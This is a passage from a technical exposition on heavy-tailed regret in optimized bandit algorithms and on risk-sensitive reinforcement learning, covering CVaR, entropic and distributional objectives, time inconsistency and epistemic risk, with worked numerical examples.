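where n is the number of times the agent has played that arm and t is the total number of plays. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks with each play of the arm and grows very slowly while the agent plays other arms. This approach is known as optimism, and researchers also use it to learn cautious policies.

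Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that there is a limit to how little an agent can explore. Take any algorithm whose plays of inferior arms grow more slowly than any power of T on every bandit in a given class. With bell-curve rewards, its average number of plays of an inferior arm must eventually reach about

(2σ² / Δ²) log T

For other reward families, Δ²/2σ² becomes the KL divergence between the inferior arm's distribution and one with the best arm's mean. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call an algorithm optimized if it reaches this limit. Their examples include KL-UCB, which generalizes the rule above, and Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far.

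### How one bad reward can shut out the best arm

Suppose, as in Fan and Glynn's simulations, that arm A has a mean reward of 0.1, arm B has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1. Over a million plays, an optimized algorithm plays B about 2,800 times on average, for a regret of about 280.

Suppose the first reward from A is −5. With n = 1, A's index is −5 + √(2 log t). B's average settles near 0 and its bonus soon becomes tiny, so the agent keeps playing B until A's bonus exceeds 5. That takes about 280,000 plays because the bonus grows only as √(log t). During those plays, the agent gets a very precise estimate of B's mean but no new information about A.

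If the second reward from A is an ordinary 0.1, A's average rises to −2.45 and its index to about 1.1, well above B's. That one reward is enough to end the mistake, but by then the mistake has added 28,000 to the regret.

The wait depends strongly on how bad the first reward was. These figures assume that B's average stays at 0.

| First reward from A | Chance of a reward this low | Next play of A |
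|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 in 1,000 | about play 190 |
| −4 | 1 in 48,000 | about play 3,900 |
| −5 | 1 in 5.9 million | about play 280,000 |

From the first row of the table to the last, the chance falls by a factor of about 5,700 while the wait grows by a factor of 1,500, so the damage grows almost as fast as its probability shrinks. Several moderately bad rewards in a row can also cause a long wait, so the true chance of one is higher than the value in the table.

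### Why the probability is about 1/T

A short calculation covers all such histories. Suppose A's first n rewards average g below B's mean. For the agent to ignore A until play T, A's bonus must still be smaller than g at that point, which requires

n ≈ 2σ² log T / g²

The average of these n rewards must also be Δ + g below A's true mean. For a bell curve, the probability of this is roughly

exp(−n(Δ + g)² / 2σ²) = T^(−(1 + Δ/g)²)

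If g equals Δ, the probability is T⁻⁴, which is negligible. If g is ten times Δ, the probability is about T^(−1.2), and as g grows further the exponent approaches −1. Very large regret is thus most likely to occur when the best arm gives a short series of very low rewards and the algorithm rarely chooses it afterwards.

The opposite mistake, overrating B, is far less dangerous. B would have to keep producing unusually high rewards for its average to stay above A's for most of the run, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the inferior arms' averages are close to their true means, so the agent has an accurate estimate of the arm it keeps playing.

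Ignoring A for most of the run leads to a regret of about ΔT. If this happens with a probability of order 1/T, it adds only a constant to the average regret, so it is hardly visible in the average.

### The regret distribution

Fan and Glynn turn this argument into a theorem. For an optimized algorithm and a suitable family of rewards, including bell curves and most continuous distributions,

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

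for x from any small fixed power of T up to a fixed fraction of the maximum regret. The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that approaches 1 as T grows. Factors that change more slowly than any power of x can still matter in practice, as they do in the table above. This is the tail of a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a distribution so heavy-tailed that it has no mean. Here the tail is truncated, because regret can't exceed the cost of playing the worst arm every time.

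The tail is nearly as heavy as the average regret allows. By Markov's inequality, the probability that regret exceeds cT is at most the average regret divided by cT, which is of order log T / T for an optimized algorithm.

Ordinary runs do not reveal the tail of the regret distribution. Fan and Glynn cite a central limit theorem for UCB and Thompson sampling, which implies that typical regrets form a bell curve. For arms A and B and a million plays, the curve has a mean of about 280 and a standard deviation of about 105. A regret of 28,000 would be more than 260 standard deviations above the mean, so such a run would almost never happen if all regrets followed this curve.

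Because of the tail, the average of R(T)^p grows roughly as fast as T^(p−1) or faster for any p above 1. The average squared regret therefore grows at least about as fast as T, although the average regret grows only as log T. Someone who minds one large loss more than many small ones would judge an optimized algorithm very differently from someone who looks only at the average.

Rewards of 0 or 1 make the tail lighter, because no single reward can be extremely low. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 in 50% of plays and B does so in 40%. The most likely way for KL-UCB to leave A unplayed until play 10,000 is for A to give 0 in each of its first 18 plays, which has a probability of about 1 in 260,000. If we replace 10,000 with T, the probability is about T^(−1.36), which still falls more slowly than an exponential.

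*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes of rewards, such as all distributions within a known range. It proves that the regret of a generalized version of KL-UCB has a tail no heavier than about 1/x. It also finds the exact exponent for rewards that take a known, finite set of values, but a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds for general bounded rewards. The exponent must depend on the particular arms, since a best arm that always gives the same reward can't start with a run of unusually low ones.

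### When the algorithm's assumptions are wrong

The UCB bonus contains the variance σ², which the designer has to supply. If the true variance is σ₀², the calculation above uses σ² for the number of plays and σ₀² for the probability of bad luck, so the exponent changes from −1 to

−σ² / σ₀²

If the designer assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 2, the exponent is −½, so the probability of a regret of order T is about 1/√T. The average number of plays of the inferior arm then grows roughly as √T or faster. Underestimating the noise therefore increases the average regret as well as the probability of very large regret.

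Fan and Glynn show that correlated rewards do similar harm even if the assumed distribution of each reward is correct. Bad rewards then tend to follow one another, which makes a bad start more likely than under the algorithm's assumptions. If a fraction β of each deviation from the mean carries over to the next play of the same arm, the tail exponent is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β), or −⅓ for β = 0.5. The tails in their simulations approximately matched this bound.

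These results weaken the argument that a probability of 1/T is too small to matter. That argument depends on the rewards behaving as the designer assumed, which real rewards are unlikely to do exactly.

### Paying for a thinner tail

More exploration makes long mistakes less likely. Fan and Glynn multiply the log t term inside the UCB bonus by 1 + b. This changes the tail of the regret distribution from about 1/x to x^(−(1+b)) or thinner, and multiplies the average regret by 1 + b. Conversely, they prove that if an algorithm's probability of regret of order T falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)) on every bandit in the class, its average regret must be at least 1 + b times the Lai-Robbins limit.

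After a first reward of −5, the agent in the example returns to A at about play 820 with b = 1, instead of play 280,000. The average regret over a million plays doubles from about 280 to 550. For bell-curve rewards, the same change keeps the average regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to twice the assumed variance. The change seems worthwhile for most uses, but less so if each play of the inferior arm meant giving a patient the worse treatment.

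A larger bonus does not help if the index is badly designed. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) describes a rule that needs no assumed variance because it calculates each arm's upper bound from the observed rewards alone. The bound can't exceed the arm's highest observed reward. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability, and arm B always gives 1. If A's first reward is 0, its upper bound stays at 0, so in half of all runs the rule plays B forever, however large its exploration term is.

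Their remedy is forced exploration. Whenever some arm has had fewer than g(t) plays, the agent plays it, whatever its index. If g grows faster than log t, for example as (log t)², the probability of a very large regret falls faster than any power of the regret. For two bell-curve arms with the same variance, the probability of a regret of order T is about

exp(−g(T)Δ² / 2σ²)

Gupta and colleagues also prove that no policy with the same limit on average regret across such bandits can improve this exponent.

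The probability depends strongly on the gap Δ. With g(T) = (log T)², a million plays and a variance of 1, the formula gives a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ if Δ is 1, but about 39% if Δ is 0.1, which is little protection. For the smaller gap, the probability falls below 1/T only when T exceeds about 10⁸⁷. The formula leaves out lower-order terms, so these figures are approximate, but they show that a tail that is thinner in theory may not be thinner in any real run.

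Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off on a practical scale when they ran each algorithm 1,024 times for 10,000 plays on six bandits. An older algorithm, R-UCB, had the lowest median regret on four of the six but a much higher mean, because some of its runs had very high regret. Forced exploration that grew faster made such runs rarer on two of the harder bandits but increased regret on the easier ones.

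*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) examines whether a bandit policy can combine optimal average regret with a light tail, which depends on how "optimal" is defined. In *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025) describe bandit policies with exponentially light tails and near-optimal worst-case regret. This doesn't contradict Fan and Glynn, because the worst-case standard allows regret to grow as √T and so permits much more exploration than the Lai-Robbins standard.

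Making the agent risk-averse addresses a different problem. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) distinguishes the goal of light-tailed regret from that of risk-averse bandits, which rank arms by a measure such as value at risk. In the example, A and B have the same variance, so a risk-averse agent that knew both distributions would also prefer A, but while learning them it could still reject A after a bad first reward. The 5% CVaR of a single play is about −1.96 for A and −2.06 for B, so by this measure a policy stuck on B is only slightly riskier than one that always plays A.

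### From bandits to full reinforcement learning

In full reinforcement learning, an action also affects which states the agent can reach. Khodadadian and Moharrami prove tail bounds for this setting, which they describe as the first of their kind for learning in episodes. Their agents keep a table of estimates for a small number of states and add a bonus to actions they have rarely tried. Instead of the usual logarithm of the number of episodes K, the bonus contains K^α, where the designer picks α between 0 and 1. A higher α thins the extreme tail but raises the bound on average regret, much as in bandits.

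The guarantee is weak at realistic scales. For their model-based algorithm, regret concentrates below a level of

128H³SA(0.5S ln 2 + μK^α) / gap

where H is the number of steps per episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, μ scales the bonus, and "gap" is the smallest loss from any suboptimal action. Take a tiny problem with five steps, five states, two actions, a gap of 0.1, α = 0.5 and μ = 1. The level is below the maximum possible regret only after about 10¹¹ episodes. A sharper proof might lower this number.

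Khodadadian and Moharrami give upper bounds on the tail, but they do not prove that the usual logarithmic bonus produces a heavy tail in these problems. A bandit is a special case of reinforcement learning with one state and one-step episodes, so heavy tails do occur in some reinforcement learning problems, but that doesn't establish how common they are in larger ones.

Fan and Glynn's theorem doesn't directly cover DQN or PPO either. These algorithms aren't optimized in the Lai-Robbins sense, and their networks share parameters between states. An ε-greedy agent with a constant ε would also keep returning to A in the two-armed example. With ε = 0.1, it would choose A at least once every 20 plays on average, so it would almost certainly not go 280,000 plays without choosing it.

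Random actions protect less well when a reward requires several correct moves in a row. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the chance that an agent takes five particular moves that it currently rates as inferior is 0.025⁵, or about 1 in 100 million. An agent that has wrongly rejected such a route could therefore neglect it for a very long time. As in the bandit, a poor estimate prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct it, but this similarity doesn't imply that the 1/x law also holds here.

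The bad luck here comes from random rewards, unlike in the locomotion experiments, where the simulated robots could fail even in a deterministic environment because of which records an update happened to sample. If both arms of a bandit gave fixed rewards, one play of each would show which was better, and UCB could not make this mistake. The agent's averages summarize its data correctly, but the data on A are too few and unlucky, so the failure combines learning risk with ignorance.

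Some training runs, such as the collapses in Ding's simulations and the failed DoubleDQN runs on Freeway, look like the bandit's early mistake. Neither experiment had enough runs to measure a tail, and neither tested whether a few unlucky early rewards had caused the failures.

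## Training on risk measures instead of the average return

An agent becomes more cautious if it maximizes a risk measure instead of the average return. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, class this as changing the objective, as opposed to changing how the agent explores. The objective can only reflect dangers that show up in the returns or errors the algorithm calculates it from. Damage that the next update will do usually doesn't show up in them, so the agent's caution may not prevent training from ending badly.

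### Learning from the worst episodes

The CVaR policy gradient changes the policy to raise the average of the worst fraction α of returns. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes under the current policy, finds the VaR, and makes the actions in the episodes below it less likely:

∇CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) E[1(G ≤ VaR_α) · (G − VaR_α) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The term 1(G ≤ VaR_α) is 1 for the worst episodes and 0 for the rest. Moving θ in the direction of the sum would make an episode's actions more likely. Since G − VaR_α is never positive for the worst episodes, the update moves θ the opposite way.

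The VaR also shifts when the policy changes, but the formula doesn't need a term for this shift. CVaR is the maximum of q − (1/α)E[max(q − G, 0)] over q, and the maximizing q is the VaR. At the maximum, a small change in q has no first-order effect on this expression.

In the earlier table, the two lowest of policy A's ten returns were 2 and 9, and its 20% VaR was 9. The return of 9 gets a weight of 9 − 9 = 0, so only the episode with a return of 2 changes the policy.

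The gradient can even vanish. Suppose an agent earns 1 for solving a task and 0 for failing, and fails in 70% of episodes. The worst 5% of returns and the VaR are all 0, so every weight is 0 and the agent learns nothing from its successes. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) calls the neglect of good outcomes "blindness to success", a term from earlier work. One remedy is to maximize a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR.

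With α = 5% and a batch of 1,000 episodes, the CVaR update depends on only 50 of them, which makes it noisier than an ordinary policy gradient update. If returns follow a bell curve and each episode's update direction is unrelated to its return, the CVaR gradient has about 2.5 times the standard deviation of an ordinary policy gradient that measures returns from their mean. It would need about 6,300 episodes to match the precision that the ordinary gradient gets from 1,000. Rare disasters may also be absent from the batch. If a disaster occurs in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of not including it.

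A cautious objective can increase learning risk if it makes the updates noisier, because noisier updates produce a wider range of policies at the same learning rate. Prashanth and Fu consider variance reduction necessary for CVaR, for example by sampling bad episodes more often and correcting their weights. In 2022 they knew of no reinforcement learning algorithm that did this and provably converged.

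The CVaR gradient responds to environment risk, and to exploration risk if the batch contains the agent's random actions. It doesn't respond to ignorance, because a danger the agent has never encountered hasn't lowered any of its returns. It also doesn't respond to learning risk, because every return in the batch comes from the policy before the update.

### Exponential weights

The entropic objective, (1/β) log E[exp(βG)], uses every episode but gives the worst ones much more weight. Its gradient is

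(1/β) E[(w − 1) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)], where w = exp(βG) / E[exp(βG)]

Subtracting 1 from w leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes the weights easier to read. For policy A with β = −0.5, the episode with a return of 2 gets a weight of (w − 1)/β = −15.9, and the other nine get between +1.5 and +1.9. Unlike the CVaR gradient, this gradient makes the actions in good episodes more likely. But the update is still noisy, because the episode with a return of 2 contributes 89% of E[exp(βG)].

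The exponential also causes numerical problems. For a return of 200, exp(βG) is about 10⁻⁸⁷ when β = −1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0, and about 10⁸⁷ when β = 1, which is too large to store. Granados and Pacheco avoid this by training the critic to output the logarithm of the exponential value, and by normalizing and clipping its gradients. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, their critic led to optimal policies at all four values of β they tried, from −1 to 1, while a critic that stored the exponential directly succeeded at only one.

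Granados and Pacheco also tested their full algorithm, rsEAC, on three simulated robots, adding random noise to the reward in one region. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 for Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 7 for Ant. Over ten runs per task, rsEAC learned to stay mostly out of the noisy region and earned average returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. They note that the exponential may still destabilize training in some settings and that β needs tuning for each task.

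Of the methods that use a risk measure, the entropic objective comes closest to covering learning risk. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use a known identity to bound how far the average return can fall when the distribution of trajectories changes. If the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is at most ε, and β is negative, then

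new average return ≥ (1/β) log E[exp(βG)] − ε/|β|

For β = −0.5 and ε = 0.5, the guarantee is 6.4 − 1 = 5.4 for policy A and 9.1 − 1 = 8.1 for policy B. Noorani and colleagues apply the bound to changes in the environment. They trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. An ordinary actor-critic agent did much worse when the length changed, and they report that the exponential version was more robust. This robustness helps with ignorance as long as the new conditions resemble the training conditions.

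The same inequality applies to a policy update, because the proof only uses the two trajectory distributions. But it gives no guarantee in the locomotion tests of Rahn and colleagues, where the simulator and the tested policies were deterministic. A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator produces only one trajectory from a given starting state. Any update that changes this trajectory makes the KL divergence infinite, which makes the bound vacuous.

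### Learning the whole return distribution

An ordinary critic estimates one number for each state and action. A distributional critic estimates many quantiles of the return, so the algorithm can calculate CVaR or another risk measure from its output. Let qᵢ be the estimate for quantile τᵢ, and compare it with a target return y:

- if y is above qᵢ, raise qᵢ by ητᵢ
- if y is below qᵢ, lower qᵢ by η(1 − τᵢ)

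The estimate for the 5% quantile rises by 0.05η when a target is above it and falls by 0.95η when a target is below it. These movements balance on average when 5% of targets lie below the estimate. The target is usually the reward plus a discounted quantile of the next state's estimated return, so bootstrapping spreads errors here too.

In principle, a distributional critic captures the risk from the environment and from the evaluated policy's random actions. Its estimates also reflect earlier policies, because the learned distribution lags behind the policy. Suppose a deterministic agent always earns 100, and then an update breaks its policy so that it always earns 20. With a step size of η = 0.1, the estimated 5% quantile falls by 0.095 per correction and takes about 840 corrections to reach 20, while the estimated 95% quantile falls by 0.005 per correction and takes 16,000.

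Suppose another update repairs the policy after 1,000 corrections. By then the 5% quantile has already fallen to 20, and it takes 16,000 corrections to climb back to 100. The critic therefore shows no risk just after the first update, when every episode fails, and still shows a large lower tail long after the second, when no episode does. A neural network with an adaptive learning rate would change its estimates at other speeds, but under the basic rule every quantile except the median rises and falls at different speeds.

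Because of the lag, a wide learned distribution isn't good evidence of environment risk while the policy is changing. It isn't a reliable measure of learning risk either, since it reflects past updates rather than the possible results of the next one. Jabs and colleagues use a distributional critic for a different purpose, penalizing its moments to stabilize updates.

### Plans that stop looking best midway

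Using the critic's distributions to choose the action with the best CVaR in each state may not maximize the CVaR of the whole episode.

Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries. On 10 of them the road is blocked, and the return is 0. On the other 90 the road is clear, and the robot can take either the main street or a shortcut. The main street always gives a return of 10, while the shortcut gives 20 on 81 trips and 5 on the other 9.

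Before setting out, the robot compares the 20% CVaR of the two plans, which is the average of the worst 20 trips.

- Main street: (10 × 0 + 10 × 10)/20 = 5
- Shortcut: (10 × 0 + 9 × 5 + 1 × 20)/20 = 3.25

The main street is better. But once the robot knows that the road is clear, the 20% CVaR is the average of the worst 18 of the 90 clear trips. The main street still gives 10, whereas the shortcut gives (9 × 5 + 9 × 20)/18 = 12.5. The robot would therefore abandon the plan that was best at the start, a problem called time inconsistency.

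The reversal happens because blocked trips make up half of the worst 20. At the start, only the 10 worst clear trips count towards the objective, which is 11% of all clear trips. A robot that keeps to this objective therefore has to become more cautious after good luck. If it uses a fixed level of 20% in every state, it becomes too bold.

There are three ways to apply CVaR over several steps. A static measure applies it once, to the return of the whole episode. A nested measure applies it at every step, to the reward plus the nested value of the next state:

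ρ(R₀ + γρ(R₁ + γρ(R₂ + …)))

In each state, the iterative method that Moghimi and Ku criticize picks the action whose learned return distribution has the best CVaR.

| Method | Choice when the road is clear | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Main street | 5 |
| Nested | Shortcut | 6.25 |
| Iterative | Shortcut | 3.25 |

The nested value of 6.25 is the average of 0 and 12.5. It isn't the CVaR of any plan available to the robot, which makes it hard to interpret. The nested value is too optimistic in this example, but over long episodes it can be far too pessimistic. Suppose each of 100 steps earns 1 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise, independently. The 20% CVaR of each step is 0.5, so the undiscounted nested value is 50. But the total return is usually close to 90, and its 20% CVaR is about 86.

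The nested measure has the advantage that it can be computed recursively, one step at a time, and a plan that is optimal under it at the start stays optimal later. Kose and Ruszczynski (2020), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, prove that suitable temporal-difference methods for such measures converge with probability one. But Moghimi and Ku point out that computing the policy gradient requires the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent normally doesn't know.

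The static measure is easier to interpret but lacks the simple recursion. To act consistently, the agent needs to know the reward and discounting accumulated so far, so Moghimi and Ku add both to the state. Without discounting, the entropic measure has both advantages because its static and nested versions are identical.

An agent can be consistent within an episode and still change its choices during training. The static value of 5 was calculated on the assumption that the robot will still take the main street when it finds the road clear. If an update changes that choice before the next delivery, the value no longer applies.

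### Static risk in a modern actor-critic

Moghimi and Ku's algorithm alternates between two steps. For CVaR, the first step takes the VaR of the whole episode's return G from a distributional critic and fixes it as a threshold q. The second step trains the policy to maximize the average of min(G, q), so any return beyond q adds nothing. With q fixed, this is an ordinary average-return problem on the enlarged state.

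They prove that in the exact version of this procedure, no round makes the objective worse. The procedure can still get stuck, and for the delivery robot the result depends on the starting policy. If the robot starts with the main street, q is 10. The average capped return on a clear road is then 10 for the main street and 9.5 for the shortcut, so the robot stays with the main street. If it starts with the shortcut, q is 20 and the averages are 10 for the main street and 18.5 for the shortcut, so it stays with the shortcut, although the CVaR of that plan is only 3.25.

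The experiments combine CVaR with the mean, giving CVaR 80% of the weight on the robot tasks. The scores below are 20% CVaRs averaged over five seeds, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. DSAC is SAC with a distributional critic.

| Task | TD3, average return | TD3, static risk | DSAC, average return | DSAC, iterative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 76.4 | 93.3 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
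| Hopper | 95.3 | 99.1 | 52.9 | 46.6 |
| Walker2D | 67.0 | 93.6 | 31.0 | 27.3 |

Training on static risk improved tail returns on all three tasks, while training on iterative risk lowered them on two. The gains are clearest for HalfCheetah because the Walker2D and Hopper scores varied more between seeds. The static and iterative results aren't directly comparable because their underlying algorithms differ. In a separate test on a simulated trading task, where only the risk measure changed, the iterative version was more conservative and earned lower average returns.

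In a simulated HIV treatment task where the drugs' effectiveness varies from step to step, TD3 with a static risk measure had a 10% CVaR score of 53.8, compared with 30.8 for DSAC with an iterative risk measure.

In the robot experiments, the researchers added the environment risk themselves. HalfCheetah, for example, has a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step on which it runs too fast. Without such additions, only the starting state is random in these simulators. Yet Rahn and colleagues found that a single update could halve the return even from a fixed starting state. Scores for trained policies can't show whether a risk objective makes such drops less common.

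Moghimi and Ku's portfolio experiment provides more evidence about learning risk. Agents divided money between American shares, gold and cash, and learned from a fixed set of records, so luck in exploration during training could not change the data. The table gives scores for the training period, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Weight on the mean | Average return | 20% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
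| 100% | 93.9 ± 1.4 | 6.9 ± 3.1 |
| 40% | 88.7 ± 4.6 | 14.4 ± 15.1 |
| 20% | 80.3 ± 5.4 | 28.6 ± 24.4 |
| 0% (CVaR only) | 80.8 ± 11.3 | 22.7 ± 48.0 |

Training on CVaR alone tripled the average tail score but made the standard deviation between seeds about 15 times as large. If the scores were normally distributed, about a third of the CVaR-only runs would have a tail score below 0, compared with about 1% of the runs trained on the mean. On later market data, the CVaR-only score was again higher on average but varied widely, at 33.2 ± 40.6. A single agent trained this way may well have a worse tail score than one trained on the mean.

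Moghimi and Ku found that their objective sometimes reduced performance on robot tasks learned from fixed datasets. On Hopper, for instance, it lowered the 20% CVaR score from 56.6 to 43.4. They plausibly attribute this to noisy tail estimates. They also attribute the strong result with 20% of the weight on the mean to more stable training.

### Giving bad surprises more weight

Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a method in 2002 that doesn't require a return distribution at all. It changes the size of each temporal-difference correction according to its sign:

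V(s) ← V(s) + η(1 − κ)δ if δ ≥ 0

V(s) ← V(s) + η(1 + κ)δ if δ < 0

The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1, and a positive κ makes the agent cautious. With κ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, an error of +10 raises the estimate by 0.5, and an error of −10 lowers it by 1.5. Under the ordinary rule, both changes would be 1.

Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a state worth 60 or one worth 40, with no reward or discounting on the way. The ordinary estimate settles at 50. With κ = 0.5, it settles where upward and downward corrections balance:

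0.5 × (60 − V) = 1.5 × (V − 40), so V = 45

The agent would therefore prefer a certain 47 to this gamble.

Suppose instead that the world is deterministic and the state always leads to the same next state, whose true value is 50. Training on other states keeps shifting the estimate of that value, so it is 60 on half of the visits and 40 on the other half. The errors are the same as in the gamble, so V again settles around 45. The agent would again prefer a certain 47, even though the route it rejects always returns 50.

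The rule can't distinguish bad luck from a value estimate that has just moved, because δ contains both r and V(s'). An error of −10 might mean that the agent landed in a bad state, or that an update lowered the estimate of a good one. The rule therefore reacts to some effects of training, but treats them as environment risk. This caution is useful only if the shifting estimates reflect a real danger. Jabs and colleagues found that value estimates after an update tracked the returns that followed fairly well on HalfCheetah but poorly on Walker2D.

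*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) generalizes the rule by passing the error through a utility function, which in effect changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities. The paper proves that a Q-learning version converges. This version also fits the choices of human subjects better than standard Q-learning does.

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that the original rule has no formal match to the entropic measure. They replace the two fixed factors with one that changes smoothly with the error:

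V(s) ← V(s) + 2ηδ / (1 + exp(−βδ))

With β = −0.1, this multiplies errors of +10 and −10 by 0.54 and 1.46, but errors of +1 and −1 by 0.95 and 1.05. Small fluctuations therefore affect the estimate much less than large ones. If the targets are normally distributed, the estimate settles exactly at the entropic value, μ + (β/2)σ², where μ and σ² are the targets' mean and variance. In a test with uniformly distributed targets, the estimates were biased but still rose with β.

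### Does the caution last in a deterministic world?

The following argument suggests that the rule of Mihatsch and Neuneier has no lasting effect on value estimates when nothing is random.

1. In a deterministic world, a fixed deterministic policy always obtains the same reward and next state from a given state.
2. At convergence, repeated corrections no longer change the estimate of any state the policy visits.
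3. Each correction is η(1 − κ)δ or η(1 + κ)δ. If κ is strictly between −1 and 1, it can be zero only if δ is zero.
4. Zero error in every visited state means that V(s) = r + γV(s') throughout, which is the ordinary equation for the policy's true return.
5. So κ changes how the estimates reach their final values, but not the values themselves.

Murphy's five-cell column illustrates this. With η = 1 and κ = 0.5, the estimate for moving down into the goal is 0.5 after the first success, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, approaching the usual value of 1. At κ = 1 the third premise fails. The rule then ignores positive errors, so an agent whose estimates start at 0 never learns that reaching the goal has value.

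An experiment by Granados and Pacheco offers indirect support. On CartPole, which they describe as deterministic, their entropic critic learned values close to those of an ordinary DQN. This is expected because any sensible risk measure of a guaranteed outcome equals that outcome. They tested a different rule, though, so the result supports the general idea but not every step of the argument.

The conclusion is also limited because random exploration can keep the errors from vanishing. In the cliff-walking cell five moves from the goal, SARSA's average target was −8.8. If the estimates for the next cell stay fixed, κ = 0.5 makes SARSA settle at −13.8 instead, so the edge looks even worse. Q-learning's target doesn't depend on the random next action, so its errors can still vanish and κ makes no lasting difference.

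Neural networks create another exception because they can make different states share an estimate. If two states have true values of 60 and 40, no single estimate is correct for both. When the agent visits them equally often, the ordinary rule settles at 50 and the cautious rule at 45. Training may also never settle, as with DoubleDQN on Pong.

Even when values are stored in a table and the agent takes no random actions, the path of learning can determine the final policy. Suppose a greedy agent chooses between route A, which it correctly values at 8, and route B, which is worth 10 but which it values at 9. It takes B and reaches a state where the next move earns the 10. Its estimate for that state is only 7.5, so the error for B is 7.5 − 9 = −1.5. With η = 0.5, the ordinary rule lowers B's estimate to 8.25, which is still above A's 8, so the agent keeps choosing B. The first trip also raises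 the next state's estimate to 8.75, so B's estimate climbs towards 10 from the second trip on.

With κ = 0.5, the same error lowers B's estimate to about 7.9. The agent switches to A and, without exploration, never returns to B. Its errors from then on are all zero, which meets the argument's condition, but it earns 8 per episode instead of 10.

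## Caution about what the agent has not yet learned

An agent can't learn from its own returns to avoid a danger it has never encountered. To be cautious about such dangers, it needs some measure of how little it knows. That measure should shrink as the agent gathers data, but the noise that training adds to the value function might not.

Suppose a state gives random rewards with a standard deviation of 10 and then ends the episode. If the agent averages all n rewards it has received there, the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 10/√n, which is 1 after 100 visits and 0.1 after 10,000. If it uses the ordinary update with a constant learning rate of η = 0.1, the standard deviation settles at

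10 × √(η/(2 − η)) ≈ 2.3

The second agent's error is 2.3 after 100 visits and still 2.3 after 10,000, because the most recent rewards always dominate its estimate. Both agents have the same data, so this remaining error comes from the second agent's update rule. DoubleDQN's churn on Pong likewise continued long after the agent had enough data to play well. Most of the methods below respond only to a lack of data.

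### Risk across plausible models

One way to represent ignorance is to list the environments that could have produced the data. Each candidate is a model μ, a full set of transition probabilities and rewards, and the agent holds a belief ξ(μ), the probability that μ is the true one. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply the entropic risk measure across these models:

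(1/β) log Σ ξ(μ) exp(β E_μ[G])

E_μ[G] is the policy's expected return if model μ is true. Taking this expectation first averages out the environment's randomness, so only differences in expected return between models count as risk.

Suppose policy A returns 20 or 0 with equal probability in every plausible model. Policy B always returns 20 in one model and always 0 in another, and the agent considers the two models equally likely. The next return has the same distribution under both policies, so its CVaR is the same. With β = −0.1, the measure above gives 10 for A and 5.7 for B. The agent could learn which model is true from one episode of B, but it could never learn to predict A's return.

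Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested two algorithms. The first keeps a separate value function for each model and picks the action with the best utility across all of them. They ran it about 100 times on a gridworld where the agent loses 10 points for stepping into water. Risk-seeking agents had higher regret, but cautious agents behaved almost exactly like risk-neutral ones, except that they fell into the water at slightly different rates.

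The second algorithm trains a neural network policy on models sampled from the belief. Agents had to choose when to take a financial option whose value rises and falls. Those with β = −0.001 were overly cautious, although in theory they should be the closest to risk-neutral, while those with β = −0.01 and β = −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary policy gradient agent. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis identify the algorithm's high variance as a problem to fix, so training noise, which a belief over models doesn't account for, may have affected the behaviour more than β did.

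### Bayes-adaptive planning

A Bayes-adaptive agent plans for what it will learn. Its state is a pair (s, h), where h is the history of everything it has observed, and h determines its belief. The probability of the next state averages over the models:

T⁺(s' | s, h, a) = Σ P(μ | h) T_μ(s' | s, a)

The policy maps each pair to an action, so it already specifies how the agent will change its behaviour after every possible observation. Learning is then part of one fixed plan, much as in the sceptic's argument that agent and environment form a single random process. A risk measure for this plan therefore covers the whole learning period.

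*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) includes a betting game in which the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The agent doesn't know the probability of winning. Its prior, a beta distribution with parameters 10/11 and 1/11, puts the chance of winning the first round at 91%. If it loses that round, its estimate for the next one drops to 45%.

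An agent that plans with the average odds would calculate the chance of losing all six rounds as (1/11)⁶, or 1 in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior, the chance is about 1.9%, because one loss makes further losses much more likely. This explains why a planner that used the average model and optimized the 3% CVaR ended with nothing in its worst 3% of games.

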